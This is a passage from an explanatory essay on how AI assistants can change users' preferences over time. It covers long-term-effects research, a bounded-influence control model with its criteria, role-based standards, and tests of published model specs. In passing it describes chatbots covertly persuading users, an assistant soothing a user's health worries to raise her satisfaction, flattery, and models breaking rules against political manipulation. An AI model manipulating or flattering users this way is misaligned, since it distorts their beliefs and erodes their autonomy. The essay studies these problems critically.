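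Two days is also too short to see most of the effects people worry about. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that training on immediate ratings neglects how months or years of use affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. For example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI brought early gains in productivity and a gradual loss of expertise. Each answer may have been helpful when it arrived, so rating the answers one by one would not have revealed the loss.

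Recommender systems show how the obvious response, training on long-term results, can go wrong. Platforms switched from pursuing clicks to pursuing long-term value, which they mostly measured by whether people kept using the product, but people who depend on a product also keep using it. Denton and colleagues warn that this measure can worsen addiction and the weakening of relationships, and that chatbot developers shouldn't repeat the mistake.

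Even with better measures, it is hard to tell what caused a change in a user. Someone who is lonelier after a year with a chatbot may also have changed jobs or lost a friend. Denton and colleagues accept that researchers can rarely trace such outcomes to a particular model behavior, and that diary and panel studies are hard to run at the scale training needs. They call for new ways to turn long-term evidence into training objectives but don't propose any, and they report no new experiment.

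They also accept that someone would have to decide whose welfare counts, over what period and by which values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise identifies how to balance users' short-term wishes with their long-term well-being as one of the most important open questions in assistant design.

### Limiting how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran, who divide preferences into four layers from short-term wants to abstract values, go furthest in saying what a system should do about them. They treat alignment as a control problem, like steering a ship through moving water. At each step t, their model keeps track of:

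- x, the state of the world
- θ, the person's preferences in all four layers
- b, the person's beliefs
- a, what the AI does
- m, how the product presents information and choices

The next state depends on all five:

(x, θ, b) at step t + 1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a and m at step t)

Separating a from m helps show who is responsible for an influence. In the covert persuasion experiment, the chatbot's arguments would belong to a, and the economics topics the researchers suggested on the home page to m. Retraining the model might remove the arguments, but someone would have to redesign the page to remove the suggestions.

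The system estimates the person's well-being and tries to improve it, but it may use only policies that satisfy certain criteria. Kanwal and Tran propose five criteria. The last column of the table below applies them to Alice and her soothing assistant.

| Criterion | What it requires | Would it rule out the soothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of a person's preferences shouldn't conflict too much | Probably not. Once her values have followed her appetite, she no longer feels torn |
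| Reflective endorsement | The person shouldn't look back on what happened with too much dissatisfaction | No. She is content |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences shouldn't move too far from a baseline | Yes, if the limit is tight enough |
| Epistemic integrity | The system shouldn't add to factual errors that shape preferences | Yes, if she now underestimates the risk to her health |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep her options open | Unclear. Illness would narrow her options, but a strict diet also rules things out |

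Reflective endorsement is a weak safeguard here because, as with the final reward objective, the person judges the change using the preferences that the change produced. Coherence is little better, because a system can end someone's inner conflict by wearing down her better intentions. Most of the protection therefore comes from the limits on influence and on false beliefs.

The limit on influence is stricter than it first appears. Let Δ(t) be the distance at step t between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. The criterion requires that

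Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

where δ and B are limits that someone has chosen. The sum counts the same change again at every step for which it lasts. If a tutor gives a student a taste for math that puts her 2 units from the baseline, and B is 20, the tutor has used up the whole allowance after ten steps, even though she changed only once. A small permanent change can therefore break the limit when a larger temporary one doesn't. A developer could avoid this by counting only new movement at each step, but would then need another rule to stop slow drift.

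Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance, and say that each involves a moral choice as well as a factual one. In education, they suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor, since comparing it with no teaching would make any good lesson look like excessive influence. They also think a system may sometimes need to intervene when a person's current path involves addiction or violence.

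This could be called paternalistic, because someone other than Alice would decide how much she may change and which of her beliefs are mistaken. Kanwal and Tran reply, in effect, that influence is unavoidable, so it is better to state the standards openly than to hide them in a product's design. That seems right, since a company that trains only on thumbs-up ratings has also decided which changes in its users to encourage, without asking them. But openness doesn't settle who should set the limits, and a company with a financial interest in its users' habits is a poor choice to set them alone.

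The proposal also needs more information than any developer has, since the system would have to infer people's hidden preferences and beliefs and compare them with a baseline that nobody can observe. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point and report no experiments. They would use the full method only for products that people use for a long time or that strongly influence them, so a tool that converts spreadsheets would not need to model its users' values.

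### Training an assistant to do its job well

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether AI should be aligned to an individual's preferences at all. They accept that when a person changes her mind because she learned a fact, an assistant can sensibly aim for what she would want if she were well informed. But her preferences can also change through drift, by her own choice, or because she has adapted to bad circumstances, and then the later preference may be no better informed than the earlier one. In that case, learning more about her preferences would not tell the assistant which to serve.

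Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training an assistant to meet the standards of its role. A good accountant, for example, gives the client's preferences a lot of weight but doesn't simply do whatever the client prefers. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. The reward model therefore learns a rough version of those standards rather than the raters' personal preferences. They think a score learned this way is often good enough for a narrow tool that buys groceries or plans a trip.

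They describe an ideal general assistant, which doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants or that a preference in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard and the options aren't really comparable, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognizes that people's values can take priority over their immediate requests. It lets those values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help a user harm someone.

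By this standard, Alice's assistant should not have soothed her worries to raise her satisfaction, however content she became. It would also have had a duty to take her earlier request into account. The ideal is less clear about whether the assistant should order the fast food now. Her long-standing concern for her health might take priority over tonight's request, but the assistant is also supposed to respect her autonomy and let her values change. It could remind her of what she had asked for and why, then do as she decides. A decent human assistant might do the same, though this would disappoint the earlier Alice, who had asked the assistant to refuse.

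The main practical advantage of such a standard is that an assistant can follow it without knowing exactly why each user changed. For example, a rule against flattering people applies whether or not they already like flattery. But the standard also forbids manipulation and permits legitimate change, so someone still has to distinguish the two, and theories of legitimate change only partly explain how.

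The standards for a role can also change along with people's preferences, for example if flattering chatbots persuade everyone that a good assistant is a flattering one. A developer could check for this by having raters judge the same saved answers each year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide the standards collectively. They haven't tested whether a model trained on role-based standards changes its users less than one trained on users' own ratings.

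### Rules that developers publish

AI companies have begun to write such standards down. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, and Anthropic has what it calls a constitution for Claude. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question the tradeoffs. Public rules make this somewhat easier. If a company says that its model won't manipulate people's political views, outsiders can test the model against that promise, but they can't test it against a reward model that stays inside the company.

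*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers this way. It gave models prompts related to each rule and had an AI judge decide whether the answers complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. In these comparisons, each model judged its own answers, so a model that misunderstood a rule could break it and still rate its answer as compliant. Both companies have released much stronger models since then, and Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, so the percentages are mainly evidence that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it.

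OpenAI says it has changed the Model Spec substantially since the first version in 2024, as it learned more about what users prefer. Revising rules in response to users is sensible when the old rules were clumsy, but it is riskier for rules about how the AI influences users, because people who have grown used to an agreeable assistant may object to a rule meant to protect them. A company could guard against this by recording its reason for each change and checking whether new users want the same thing.

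Tests of single answers also miss influence that builds up slowly. Denton and colleagues similarly criticize training on written principles because it still mostly concerns isolated replies. An assistant might give a user good advice each time she quarrels with a friend. After a year, she may no longer ask her friends for advice, even though no single reply broke a rule against encouraging dependence. Testing whether a model follows such a rule would take an experiment lasting months.
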